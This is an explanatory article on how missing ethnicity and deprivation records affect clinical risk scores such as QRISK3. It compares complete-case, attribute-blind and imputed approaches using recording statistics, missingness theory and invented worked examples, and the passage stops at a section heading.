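# Missing ethnicity and deprivation data in clinical prediction models: complete-case, attribute-blind and imputed approaches compared

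## Why are ethnicity and deprivation missing from health records, and how are risk scores judged?

A clinical prediction model, or risk score, is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that they have or will develop a condition. Its developers take the records of many past patients, identify who had or developed the condition (the outcome), and estimate how much weight to give each characteristic, or predictor. A doctor can then enter the same characteristics for a new patient to get their estimated risk.

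QRISK3, a British example, estimates the chance that someone aged 25 to 84 without cardiovascular disease will have a first event, such as a heart attack or stroke, within ten years. GPs use it when they discuss lifestyle changes and statins, which lower cholesterol, according to Patient.info's *QRISK3 cardiovascular risk calculator*. Adults aged 40 to 74 who attend a routine NHS check should also get a score, according to NHS Health Check's *QRISK®3 Explained*. Since 2014 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes treatment guidance for the NHS in England, has advised doctors to offer a statin when the ten-year risk is 10% or more. The score matters most near this threshold, because a patient with a score of 8% and a true risk of 12% may never be offered a statin.

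The calculator on the QRISK website has fields for age, smoking, medical history and ethnicity, and one for the postcode with the instruction "leave blank if unknown". The calculator uses the postcode to find a deprivation index, a score for the material disadvantage of the patient's area. Ethnicity and deprivation are sensitive attributes, meaning characteristics that raise concerns about unequal treatment.

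A predictor can be useful without causing the disease, as long as it carries information about risk that the other predictors lack. Ethnicity and deprivation do not cause heart attacks in the way that high blood pressure does. Ethnicity is a label that mixes ancestry, culture, language, religion and nationality, and an area deprivation score describes a patient's neighbours as much as the patient. But two 50-year-olds with the same blood pressure and smoking status can differ in diet, working conditions, inherited susceptibility and the care they have had, and ethnicity and deprivation correlate with many of these differences. Health records often lack one or both. A developer can then drop the patient, drop the predictor or estimate the missing value, and the harm each choice does depends on which patients have missing data.

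### Recording rates for ethnicity

In the largest count, *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records* (Pineda-Moncusí, Allery and colleagues, 2024) found an ethnicity in the GP records of 83.3% of 61.8 million people in England. Adding hospital admission records raised the figure to 93.9%. *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording* (Andrews, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) found similar results for 25 million patients in OpenSAFELY, a secure platform for analysing English GP records: 78.2% from GP records alone and 92.5% with hospital data. Emergency departments record ethnicity about as often as GPs do. *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* (Dean and Ruddle, 2026) found no usable ethnicity for 14.9% of 24.2 million attendances from 2023/24.

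Ethnicity is recorded much less often in CPRD GOLD, a research database of GP records from all four UK countries. Its January 2024 release has an ethnicity for 59.1% of 17.6 million past and present patients: 71.1% in England, 48.3% in Scotland, 31.6% in Wales and 31.4% in Northern Ireland. The overall figure drops to 49.1% for patients who are still registered, even though current patients have fuller records than the whole set within each country. This is because only about 57,000 of the 3.0 million current patients are in England, where 89.1% have an ethnicity recorded. The amount of missing data a developer faces therefore depends heavily on the choice of database.

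American figures vary just as widely. In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the records of 5.86 million primary care patients to their census answers and found that 19.3% had no race or ethnicity in the health record. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* reports that the share was about 63% among family members covered by the US military's health system. Still, ethnicity is one of the better-recorded social characteristics. In *Recording of wider determinants of health in UK primary care*, Axson, White and colleagues (2026) examined UK GP data from 2021–22 and found a code for religion in 7.05% of records and for country of birth in 3.65%.

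### Who has no recorded ethnicity

Ethnicity is missing mostly for people who seldom see a doctor. In Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues' data, people whose ethnicity was still missing after linkage to hospital records had a median age of 35, compared with 42 for those with ethnicity in their GP record, and 58.6% were male, compared with 48.9%. They were also healthier: 2.8% had diabetes and 6.7% had high blood pressure, compared with 7.2% and 15.3%. Some of that difference must reflect their younger age. Emergency records also fit the explanation that more contact gives staff more chances to ask about ethnicity. Dean and Ruddle found that ethnicity was unknown for 17.2% of patients who came once in the year and 9.4% of those who came more than ten times.

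The link between missing ethnicity and deprivation is less clear than summaries of this research suggest. Counts in the published tables for the 61.8 million records show that ethnicity is missing for 4.9% of people in the most deprived tenth of areas and 6.8% in the least deprived tenth. Mean body mass index was also slightly lower in people without a recorded ethnicity (26.4 against 27.3). Yet a public poster about the same records, the University of Oxford's *Ethnicity, Data, Health Research Project*, lists "socially deprived" and "raised body mass index" among the features of this group. Andrews and colleagues found almost no gradient, with GP recording rates within 1.2 percentage points of each other across the five deprivation groups. On this evidence, missing ethnicity in English GP records is not mainly a problem of poor areas. However, in both datasets, ethnicity is missing more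 often than average for people with no deprivation score.

Local recording habits also matter. Dean and Ruddle fitted decision trees, which repeatedly split records on whichever variable best separates known from unknown ethnicity. Some twenty variables were available, including age, deprivation and severity of illness, but the trees used only the site that provided the care. Among private and other independent providers, the share of records with unknown ethnicity ranged from 2% to 99.9%. Site is still far from a full explanation, because the trees' balanced accuracy was between 64% and 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

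Patients with no recorded ethnicity also tend to be missing data on other predictors. In the national GP data, body mass index was missing for 77.3% of them, compared with 51.3% of patients whose GP record included their ethnicity.

### Wrong and conflicting records

Staff can enter an ethnicity code at any visit, so one person can collect several. Excluding "not stated" codes, Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues found more than one ethnicity code for 10.3% of people with the detailed codes that GPs use, and for 19.0% of people in hospital data. Many of these conflicts are mild, such as "British" beside "any other White background". When Andrews and colleagues sorted the codes into five broad groups, only 3.1% of patients had an entry that clashed with their latest one. Clashes were least common among patients whose latest code was White (1.1%), and more common among those coded Asian (6.4%), Black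 (14.6%), Other (22.4%) and Mixed (32.2%).

A patient's ethnicity can be recorded consistently and still be wrong. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* (Razieh, Powell and colleagues, 2025) compared four NHS sources with the answers that the same people gave in the 2021 census. Of the people recorded as White British, at least 96% had given that answer in the census. Agreement was at most 75% for the Mixed categories and at most 6% for Gypsy or Irish Traveller. One known cause of error is that staff sometimes fill in the field without asking the patient. Hospital data agreed with the census less often than GP data did, so using hospital records to fill gaps in GP records makes the data more complete but somewhat less accurate.

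Some mismatches can reflect changes in how people describe themselves or in the categories on the form, rather than errors. In the American data of Ouyang and colleagues, 8.0% of patients with an entry in both sources had a different race or ethnicity in each. The researchers also compared two Census Bureau questionnaires that the same people had answered within a few years, and 5.1% of the answers differed.

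Missing and mismatched ethnicity records can together change basic health statistics. When ethnicity was taken from health records, type 2 diabetes affected 13.7% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients and 12.4% of White patients, a difference of about 1.4 percentage points. When ethnicity was taken from the census, the figures were 17.0% and 11.5%, a difference of 5.5 points.

### How patients get a deprivation score

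A patient's deprivation score is the score of the small area they live in, which a lookup file identifies from their postcode. QRISK3 uses the Townsend score, which combines census figures on unemployment, overcrowding, and households that have no car or do not own their home. The official measure in England is the Index of Multiple Deprivation. The current version, in the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025), ranks 33,755 areas of about 1,500 residents each. Income and employment each carry 22.5% of the weight, education and health 13.5% each, and crime, access to housing and services, and living environment 9.3% each. The ministry warns that the index cannot identify deprived people, because many of them live in areas that are not deprived, and many people in deprived areas are not deprived themselves. The index also cannot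 be used to compare areas in England with those in Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland.

The deprivation score depends on the patient's address, so it goes missing for different reasons from ethnicity. The Office for National Statistics' *NHS Postcode Directory User Guide* (2026) explains that a new postcode first gets an estimated map position, and that if the estimate fails, as it sometimes does, the postcode has no area code until surveyors have located the addresses. An estimate can also put the postcode in the wrong area. The developers of QRISK3 excluded patients without a Townsend score and said the usual reasons for a missing score were a recent move to a newly built house and the lack of a permanent home. A patient who moves to an older house without telling the GP still has a score, but it is the score for the old address.

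The NHS has a dummy postcode, ZZ99 3VZ, for people with no fixed address, and dummy postcodes have almost no area data attached. The patients without a deprivation score are therefore a mixture of people in new houses and people sleeping rough, whose risks have little in common. NHS-R Community's *Inclusion Health* notes that some records have the care provider's postcode instead of the dummy one. A homeless patient then gets the deprivation score of the hospital's neighbourhood, and the data don't show the error.

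Far more deprivation data can be missing when a database crosses national borders. In *Development and external validation of a risk prediction score (DASHI)*, a study of cardiovascular events after respiratory infections, deprivation was missing for 4% of patients in an English database and 50% in CPRD GOLD, mostly because the linked small-area data covered only England.

Ethnicity and deprivation data are mostly missing for different people. In the national data of Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues, 8.8% of people had no deprivation score and 6.1% had no ethnicity after linkage, but only 0.7% lacked both. These figures imply that about 14% lacked at least one.

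### Three missingness mechanisms

How a developer can safely handle a missing value depends on why it is missing. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms. Let R = 1 when the record has an ethnicity, let E be the patient's ethnicity, and let X be everything else in the record, including whether the patient had the outcome.

Ethnicity is missing completely at random when the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the patient's ethnicity or other characteristics: P(R = 1 | E, X) = P(R = 1). A computer fault that wiped the field for every twentieth patient would have this effect. The patients whose ethnicity was still recorded would then be a representative sample of all patients. The differences in age, sex and illness described above rule this out for real health records.

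Ethnicity is "missing at random", a confusing name, when the chance that it is recorded depends only on other information in the record: P(R = 1 | E, X) = P(R = 1 | X). Suppose young men often have no recorded ethnicity because they rarely visit, but among young men with the same number of visits to the same clinic, Black and White patients are equally likely to have one recorded. Age, sex, clinic and number of visits then account for the whole pattern, and a developer who has those variables can correct for it.

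Ethnicity is missing not at random when the chance that it is missing still depends on E after accounting for X. This would happen if Black patients declined to answer more often than White patients of the same age and health at the same clinic, perhaps because they trusted the clinic less. Researchers cannot detect this from the health record, because they would need the missing ethnicity values to check.

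Data from outside the health record can hint at whether ethnicity is missing not at random. Ouyang and colleagues knew from the census the ethnicity of patients whose health record lacked it. The health record had no entry for 17.7% of White patients, 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. These raw rates do not prove that the data are missing not at random. Practices with more non-White patients had more missing entries for their patients in general, so part of the difference may be due to the practice, which is in the record.

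Ethnicity is probably missing from English emergency data for a mixture of reasons. Staff should enter "not known" when they did not ask or the patient could not answer, and "not stated" when the patient declined. Dean and Ruddle found that "not known" was associated with much less complete records overall, as one would expect if it mostly reflects short visits and busy staff. A refusal is more likely to be related to ethnicity itself. Deprivation scores are clearly missing not at random for homeless people, who have no score because of the disadvantage it is meant to capture.

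### Discrimination, calibration and net benefit

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), or C-statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose a model predicted risks of 12% and 6% for two patients who had heart attacks, and 8% and 3% for two who did not. The patient who had a heart attack had the higher predicted risk in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

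Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio, the number of events divided by the number the model predicted. If 1,000 patients have an average predicted risk of 8%, the expected number of events is 80. If 100 occur, the O:E ratio is 1.25 and the model underpredicts risk. A ratio below 1 means the model overpredicts risk.

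An O:E ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out, with risks too high for some patients and too low for others. The calibration slope picks up one common form of this. To get it, analysts fit the equation

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

to the patients' outcomes, and b is the slope. The ideal is 1. Below 1, predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5, two patients whose predicted odds differ fourfold have true odds that differ only twofold, since 4 to the power 0.5 is 2.

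Net benefit measures the value of acting on the model at a given threshold. It counts the true positives (treated patients who would have had the event) and subtracts the false positives (treated patients who would not), after weighting the false positives by the odds of the threshold:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold, which determines the weight given to false positives. A doctor willing to treat at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each patient who needed one, so each false positive counts as one ninth of a true positive. If a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients and 60 of them would have had the event, its net benefit is 0.060 − 0.140 / 9 = 0.044. This is equivalent to finding 44 true positives per 1,000 patients with no false positives.

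### Good ranking, wrong risks

The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every predicted risk in a group doesn't change their order, so the group's AUROC stays the same, but its O:E ratio doubles. A model can therefore rank patients well within every group and still give one group risks that are much too low.

In a hypothetical example, a model gives two groups of 1,000 patients each the same spread of predicted risks. The predictions are correct for group A, but in group B the true risk is 1.5 times the predicted risk at every level, for a reason the predictors do not capture.

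| Predicted risk | Patients per group | Events in group A | Events in group B | True risk in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 500 | 20 | 30 | 6% |
| 8% | 300 | 24 | 36 | 12% |
| 16% | 200 | 32 | 48 | 24% |
| All | 1,000 | 76 | 114 | 11.4% |

The AUROC is 0.66 in group A and 0.67 in group B, so the model appears to rank patients slightly better in group B. The O:E ratio is 1.0 in group A and 1.5 in group B. With a treatment threshold of 10%, doctors treat only the patients in each group with a predicted risk of 16%. This is correct for group A, but in group B it leaves untreated the 300 patients with a predicted risk of 8%, whose true risk is 12% and who will have 36 events. The net benefit in group B is 0.031, but it would be 0.038 with correct risks.

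A check on the whole population could easily miss this error. If group B made up a tenth of the patients, the overall O:E ratio would be 1.05, which few developers would worry about. The error shows up only when someone calculates the ratio for each group separately, which requires knowing each patient's group.

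## What does each of the three approaches estimate?

Complete-case, attribute-blind and imputed-attribute models developed from the same records can predict three different risks for the same patient. Some of the difference is due to chance, but the predictions could differ even with unlimited data because the models estimate different probabilities.

The doctor needs the risk for similar patients in the whole population where the score will be used, including people with incomplete records. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026) use this target in their simulations in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*. Let Y = 1 if the patient has the outcome. X no longer includes the outcome and now contains only the clinical predictors, such as age and blood pressure. A is the sensitive attribute and, as before, R = 1 if the record contains it. For a model that uses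 the attribute, the target is P(Y = 1 | X, A).

### The formulas

A developer fits a complete-case model only to patients with R = 1, so the model estimates

P(Y = 1 | X, A, R = 1)

Bayes' theorem gives the gap between this probability and the target. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p):

odds in complete records = odds in all records × P(R = 1 | Y = 1, X, A) / P(R = 1 | Y = 0, X, A)

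The fraction on the right is the recording rate for patients who have the outcome divided by the rate for otherwise similar patients who do not. *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes* (2026) has the same formula on the log scale, for records in which the outcome is sometimes missing. If the fraction is 1, the complete-case model gives the right risks, however many patients the developer dropped and even if one group's ethnicity is missing more often. If it is 1.3, the model overstates the odds by 30%.

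When the fraction is the same for every patient, all the odds are wrong by the same factor, so the odds ratio between two groups is still correct. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, compare this to a case-control study, in which researchers choose participants according to whether they have the disease. Such a study gives correct odds ratios but the wrong intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of risk. A researcher who only wants to know how strongly ethnicity is associated with a disease can still use the odds ratios, but a doctor who compares a patient's risk with a 10% threshold also needs the correct intercept.

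An attribute-blind model uses all patients and ignores A, so it estimates

P(Y = 1 | X) = Σₐ P(Y = 1 | X, A = a) × P(A = a | X)

The attribute-blind approach estimates the average of the ethnic groups' risks among patients with the same values of the other predictors, weighted by each group's share of those patients. Missing ethnicity data do not affect this estimate. The prediction is right on average for these patients, but too low for any group whose risk is above that average and too high for any group whose risk is below it.

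Manski (2021) argues in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* that decisions based on P(Y | X) are never better for patients than decisions based on P(Y | X, A), and are worse whenever knowing A would change the best treatment. His argument assumes that doctors have accurate values of both probabilities. Missing data can make estimates of P(Y | X, A) inaccurate, and an attribute-blind model may then do less harm than one that uses ethnicity.

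An imputed-attribute model aims at P(Y = 1 | X, A) itself. The developer uses the patients with a recorded ethnicity to estimate how likely each group is, given the predictors and the outcome, and fills in the other records accordingly. This works if

P(A | X, Y, R = 0) = P(A | X, Y, R = 1)

The assumption is that, among patients with the same predictors and outcome, those with no recorded ethnicity have the same ethnic mix as those with one. This is another form of the "missing at random" assumption, and *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* also gives this form, for missing HIV test results. If it holds, the completed data have the right number of events in each group and the model estimates the target.

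### Case 1: patients with events have fuller records

In this invented example, ethnicity is the only predictor. A population has 80,000 majority patients with a true risk of 8% and 20,000 minority patients with a true risk of 12%. Doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, so with correct predictions they would treat only the minority patients.

In Case 1, the records for both groups contain an ethnicity for 90% of the patients who go on to have the event and 70% of those who don't. This can happen when researchers accept an ethnicity code from any date, including after the event, because patients who have a heart attack go to hospital, where staff may ask about their ethnicity.

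| Case 1 | Majority: event | Majority: no event | Majority: risk | Minority: event | Minority: no event | Minority: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients (truth) | 6,400 | 73,600 | 8.0% | 2,400 | 17,600 | 12.0% |
| Ethnicity recorded | 5,760 | 51,520 | 10.1% | 2,160 | 12,320 | 14.9% |
| Ethnicity missing | 640 | 22,080 | 2.8% | 240 | 5,280 | 4.3% |
| After imputation with the outcome | 6,400 | 73,600 | 8.0% | 2,400 | 17,600 | 12.0% |
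| After imputation without the outcome | 6,462 | 73,359 | 8.1% | 2,338 | 17,841 | 11.6% |

The complete-case developer uses the "ethnicity recorded" row. Dropping the other patients removes 10% of those with events but 30% of those without, so events are too common among the remaining patients. The fraction in the formula is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, in both groups, so the odds ratio between them is correct, at 1.57, but both risks are too high.

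The blind model gives everyone the average risk. There are 8,800 events in 100,000 patients, so the prediction is 8.8%.

For imputation with the outcome, the developer calculates the minority's share separately for patients with and without the event. Among patients with recorded ethnicity, the share is 27.3% (2,160 of 7,920) for those who had the event and 19.3% for those who did not. Applying these shares to the 880 events and 27,360 non-events with no recorded ethnicity puts 240 events and 5,280 non-events in the minority, exactly the true numbers.

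A developer who ignores the outcome can apply only one share to all patients with missing ethnicity, the 20.2% of recorded patients who belong to the minority. The patients labelled "minority" and "majority" then have the same average risk, 3.1%, although the true risks among patients with missing ethnicity are 4.3% for the minority and 2.8% for the majority. Adding these patients to the recorded ones brings the two groups' estimated risks closer together. *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, a tutorial on multiple imputation, warns that leaving out the outcome usually has this effect. *The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model* (D'Agostino McGowan, Lotspeich and Hepler, 2023) proves that imputation by random draws must use the outcome to give unbiased results, whereas imputation with a single best prediction must leave it out.

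The models lead to very different treatment decisions:

| Model in Case 1 | Predicted risk, majority and minority | O:E ratio, majority and minority | Patients treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-case | 10.1% and 14.9% | 0.80 and 0.80 | Everyone | −0.0133 |
| Attribute-blind | 8.8% and 8.8% | 0.91 and 1.36 | No one | 0 |
| Imputed with the outcome | 8.0% and 12.0% | 1.00 and 1.00 | Minority | 0.0044 |
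| Imputed without the outcome | 8.1% and 11.6% | 0.99 and 1.04 | Minority | 0.0044 |

The complete-case model ranks patients better than the blind model. Its AUROC is 0.54, the highest possible here using ethnicity alone, compared with 0.50 for the blind model. But its net benefit is lower because it leads doctors to treat 80,000 people whose risk is below the threshold. The blind model leads doctors not to treat 20,000 people who should be treated, although its overall O:E ratio is exactly 1.

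The harm from prediction errors depends on the treatment threshold. At a threshold of 5%, doctors using any model in the table would treat everyone, which would be the right decision, so the errors would do no harm.

Similar errors occur in real blind models. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used data on 18,000 American adults to predict diabetes without race or ethnicity. The predicted risks were too low for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and too high for White patients. The study compared models with and without the attribute but did not impute it.

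### Case 2: minority patients also have emptier records

In Case 2, nothing changes for the majority, but the records contain an ethnicity for only 80% of minority patients who have the event and 50% of those who do not. Recording now depends on ethnicity as well as the outcome.

| Case 2 | Majority: event | Majority: no event | Majority: risk | Minority: event | Minority: no event | Minority: risk |
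|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients (truth) | 6,400 | 73,600 | 8.0% | 2,400 | 17,600 | 12.0% |
| Ethnicity recorded | 5,760 | 51,520 | 10.1% | 1,920 | 8,800 | 17.9% |
| Ethnicity missing | 640 | 22,080 | 2.8% | 480 | 8,800 | 5.2% |
| After imputation with the outcome | 6,600 | 77,895 | 7.8% | 2,200 | 13,305 | 14.2% |

The complete-case model now predicts 17.9% for the minority, about 1.5 times the true risk. The fraction in the formula is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for the minority but still 1.29 for the majority, so the model also overestimates the odds ratio between the groups, giving 1.95 instead of 1.57. The blind model still predicts 8.8% for everyone.

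Imputation with the outcome predicts a risk of 7.8% for majority patients and 14.2% for minority patients. The minority prediction is too high because the method gives patients with missing ethnicity the same ethnic mix as recorded patients with the same outcome. Among patients without the event, the minority share is 14.6% in the recorded group but 28.5% in the missing group. The method therefore classifies thousands of event-free minority patients as majority, leaving only 15,505 minority patients in the completed data instead of 20,000.

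Imputation has corrected the overall level of risk, since the completed data contain the right total of 8,800 events, but the odds ratio is still 1.95. Without other variables, the developer can learn the association between ethnicity and the outcome only from the complete records, so imputation copies any error in that association into the filled-in records. Doctors would make the right decisions at a 10% threshold, because the estimated risks of 7.8% for the majority group and 14.2% for the minority group fall on the correct sides of it. At a 13% threshold, they would treat the whole minority group by mistake.

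Leaving the outcome out of the imputation would give 8.0% and 13.3% in this case, which is closer to the truth, but only by luck. Ignoring the outcome pulls the groups' estimates together, which offsets part of an error that pushed them apart.

A simulation with the same structure showed the same pattern. In *Population‐calibrated multiple imputation for a binary/categorical covariate in categorical regression models*, Pham, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) repeatedly simulated data for 5,000 patients with a yes-or-no outcome and a two-category predictor, then deleted the predictor for about 45% of them. When the chance of deletion depended only on the outcome, complete-case analysis gave the right odds ratio but the wrong intercept, while standard multiple imputation got both right. When the chance of deletion also depended on the predictor, both methods gave the wrong odds ratio and intercept,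 and their 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true values.

Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, extended the test to models with a second predictor that was always known. They too found that only multiple imputation that included the outcome worked when recording depended on the outcome, and that every imputation method harmed calibration when recording also depended on the missing value.

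The complete-case model is sometimes better than imputation. Suppose the records included ethnicity for 80% of majority patients and 50% of minority patients, whether or not they had the event. The complete-case model would give exactly 8% and 12%, while imputation with the outcome would give 8.2% and 12.4%. Tsvetanova and colleagues also found that complete-case analysis did better than imputation when recording depended only on the predictors.

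### How realistic are the two cases?

Pham and colleagues also studied real GP records from 404,318 Londoners, 76.6% of whom had a recorded ethnicity. The outcome was an existing diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. The odds of having a recorded ethnicity were 1.39 times as high for patients with the diagnosis as for other patients of the same age, sex and area deprivation. The equivalent odds ratio in Case 1 is 3.9, so the example greatly exaggerates the effect. With London's recording rate and odds ratio, the complete-case model in the example would predict about 8.5% and 12.8%, and doctors would treat the right patients.

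After standard imputation, the White share of patients in the London records was still higher than in the 2011 census, just as the completed data in Case 2 contain too few minority patients. Pham and colleagues concluded that whether a patient's ethnicity was recorded probably depended on ethnicity itself, as well as on diabetes and the other variables. This conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because it assumes that the patients of these practices had the same ethnic mix as London overall.

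A known population share can also help correct the error. When Pham and colleagues adjusted the imputation to match the census, the estimated odds ratios for diabetes fell in the Asian, Black and Mixed/Other groups. In Case 2, the same adjustment with the true minority share of 20% would give 8.0% and 12.0%.

### What the example leaves out

Real scores have other predictors, which can bring the blind model closer to the target. Suppose the minority made up 60% of the patients in some neighbourhoods, and each group's risk was the same there as elsewhere. A blind model that included neighbourhood would predict 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 8% = 10.4% for patients living there. This is much closer than 8.8% to the minority's true risk of 12%, but further from the majority's 8%.

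Other variables, such as the clinic, can also rescue imputation if they fully explain why minority patients have emptier records.

The example also has no sampling error, because every count equals its expected value. In a study of 2,000 patients with the same proportions, the minority group would have 400 patients and about 48 events. Even with complete records, the 95% confidence interval for the group's risk would run from roughly 9% to 15%, a range that includes the treatment threshold.

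Missing data make this worse. Martin and colleagues simulated models with ten predictors, any of which could be missing, and found that datasets meeting current minimum sizes often gave a calibration slope below the intended 0.9. In some scenarios, the models needed up to twice the minimum sample size to match a model built on complete data. But a larger sample would not correct the errors in Case 1's complete-case predictions, because they come from which patients are missing.

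The example assumes that the doctor knows each patient's ethnicity when using the score. Only the complete-case and imputed-attribute models need it. If it is missing, the doctor cannot impute it with the developer's best method, because that method uses the outcome, which has not happened yet.

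## When is it safe to drop patients with missing values?

A complete-case model gives correct risks if, among patients with the same ethnicity and the same other predictors, those who have the outcome are just as likely to have a complete record as those who do not:

P(R = 1 | Y, X, A) = P(R = 1 | X, A)

A regression in effect estimates the risk for each combination of predictor values. If half of the 60-year-old Black smokers have incomplete records, dropping them leaves fewer people from whom to estimate that group's risk. The estimate is still right on average, provided the half who remain have heart attacks as often as the half who were dropped, in which case the fraction in the complete-case formula is 1.

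The condition can hold even when ethnicity itself affects whether staff record it. *Quality of ethnicity data within Scottish health records*, a comparison with the 2011 census, reports that ethnicity was missing for 39% of "White Other British" people and 17% of Pakistani people. On its own, a difference like this biases standard multiple imputation but not a complete-case model.

Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) argue in *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR* that the complete-case condition is sometimes more believable than the "missing at random" assumption. Their example is an American survey that asked people how much they drink. Heavy drinkers may skip the question because they drink heavily, but among people who drink the same amount, blood pressure has no obvious effect on who answers. A model of blood pressure fitted only to those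 who answered would then be sound, while standard imputation of alcohol intake would bias it. Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019) also recommend complete-case analysis in such cases in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*.

Researchers can seldom tell from the records whether the condition holds. Bartlett and colleagues (2015) advise testing whether the outcome predicts missingness after adjusting for the other variables. If it does, and ethnicity is the missing variable, there are two possible explanations. The outcome may affect whether ethnicity is recorded, or ethnicity itself may affect whether it is recorded and risk may differ between ethnic groups.

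Outside knowledge can sometimes help. In the London diabetes study described earlier, White patients seemed more likely than others to have a recorded ethnicity, and type 2 diabetes is less common among White people in Britain. Those differences alone would make patients with diabetes less likely to have a recorded ethnicity. But they were more likely to have one, so the diagnosis, or the care that came with it, probably affected recording.

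### Why ethnicity recording often breaks the condition

Staff can ask about ethnicity only when a patient comes in, and ill patients come in more often. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 American patients whom anaesthetists had graded by how ill they were. Severely ill patients (class 4) had 5 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1), and nearly 7 times as many with medication orders. The pattern is weaker in English ethnicity data. Andrews and colleagues found that the share of patients with ethnicity in their GP records was at least 4 percentage points higher among those with dementia, diabetes, high blood pressure or a learning disability than in the general population.

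The condition can still hold when sicker patients have fuller records, as long as the model's predictors account for the difference. For example, a model that includes diabetes and high blood pressure already allows for the extra visits they cause. The condition fails when an illness that the model leaves out leads to both more visits and the outcome, or when the outcome brings the patient to a hospital where staff record their ethnicity.

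Prostate cancer in England is a clear case of the latter. *Lifetime risk of being diagnosed with, or dying from, prostate cancer* reports that ethnicity was unknown for 25.8% of the 102,252 new cases in 2008–2010, but for only 4.6% of the 24,363 deaths from the disease. Doctors treat most newly diagnosed men as outpatients, and outpatient staff rarely recorded ethnicity, whereas most men who die of the disease have been admitted to hospital. Dropping men with unknown ethnicity would make the disease look deadlier than it is, raising the number of deaths per 100 new cases from 24 to 31.

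Filling gaps from hospital records can strengthen this link between recording and outcome. In the data of Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues, 1.9% of people with an ethnicity in their GP record had died, compared with 3.6% of those whose ethnicity came only from hospital records and 1.0% of those with none recorded. These figures are not adjusted for age, but they are consistent with serious illness leading to ethnicity being recorded. A developer can reduce the problem by accepting only codes entered before follow-up starts, because a later heart attack cannot have caused them. However, this leaves more data missing, and undiagnosed heart disease might still have led to some of the earlier codes.

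### Effects on coefficients and baseline risk

When the condition fails, the resulting error depends on what else affects recording. The table adapts the results of Bartlett and colleagues to a model that uses ethnicity. A predictor's coefficient is its weight in the model, and the intercept sets the baseline risk. "Correct" in the table means right on average in a large sample.

| What affects whether a record is complete | Baseline risk | Coefficient for ethnicity | Other coefficients |
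|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Any predictors, including ethnicity | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The outcome only | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| The outcome and predictors other than ethnicity | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| The outcome and ethnicity | Wrong | Usually wrong | Usually wrong |

The ethnicity coefficient survives in the last row if having the event multiplies the recording rate by the same factor in every ethnic group.

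Bartlett and colleagues tested these rules on the records of 15,683 British flight crew, asking whether people with more flying hours were more likely to die within 15 years. In the full data, the odds of death were 2.0 times as high for crew with the most hours as for those with the fewest. They then repeatedly deleted about half of the records. The average estimate barely changed when deletion depended only on whether the person had died, but it rose to an odds ratio of about 16 when deletion depended on a combination of death and flying hours. They made this dependence very strong, and gaps in ethnicity recording are unlikely to distort an estimate this much.

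A milder result from the same test matters more for real risk scores. When deletion depended only on age, the estimated log odds ratio was 10% too low, although according to the table it should have been correct. The table's rules hold exactly only if the model has the right form, and this model did not allow for the weaker association between flying hours and death among older crew.

Complete-case analyses can also fail when doctors define the outcome by a cut-off on a measurement, such as blood sugar for diabetes. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* shows that the odds ratio is then biased if the measurement itself affects who has a complete record. The bias is very small when that effect is weak, even if a lot of data are missing.

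### Fewer patients in small groups

Dropping patients also makes the estimates less precise, even when the validity condition holds. Hughes and colleagues point out that imputation can improve precision most when many predictors each have a few missing values, in different patients. If ten predictors were each missing for a random 5% of patients, only 60% would have a complete record.

Excluding patients with incomplete records can remove a larger share of minority groups. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters that researchers use to select patients with adequate records, such as requiring at least one prescription or a year of follow-up. The study used four databases with about 12 million patients, and in three of them the filters removed a larger share of Black patients than of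 White patients. At Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles medical centre, the difference was statistically significant for 16 of the 19 filters. The filters removed an even larger share of patients of unknown race. The study did not fit any risk models, so it cannot show how much the filters reduce accuracy.

### Whom QRISK3 left out

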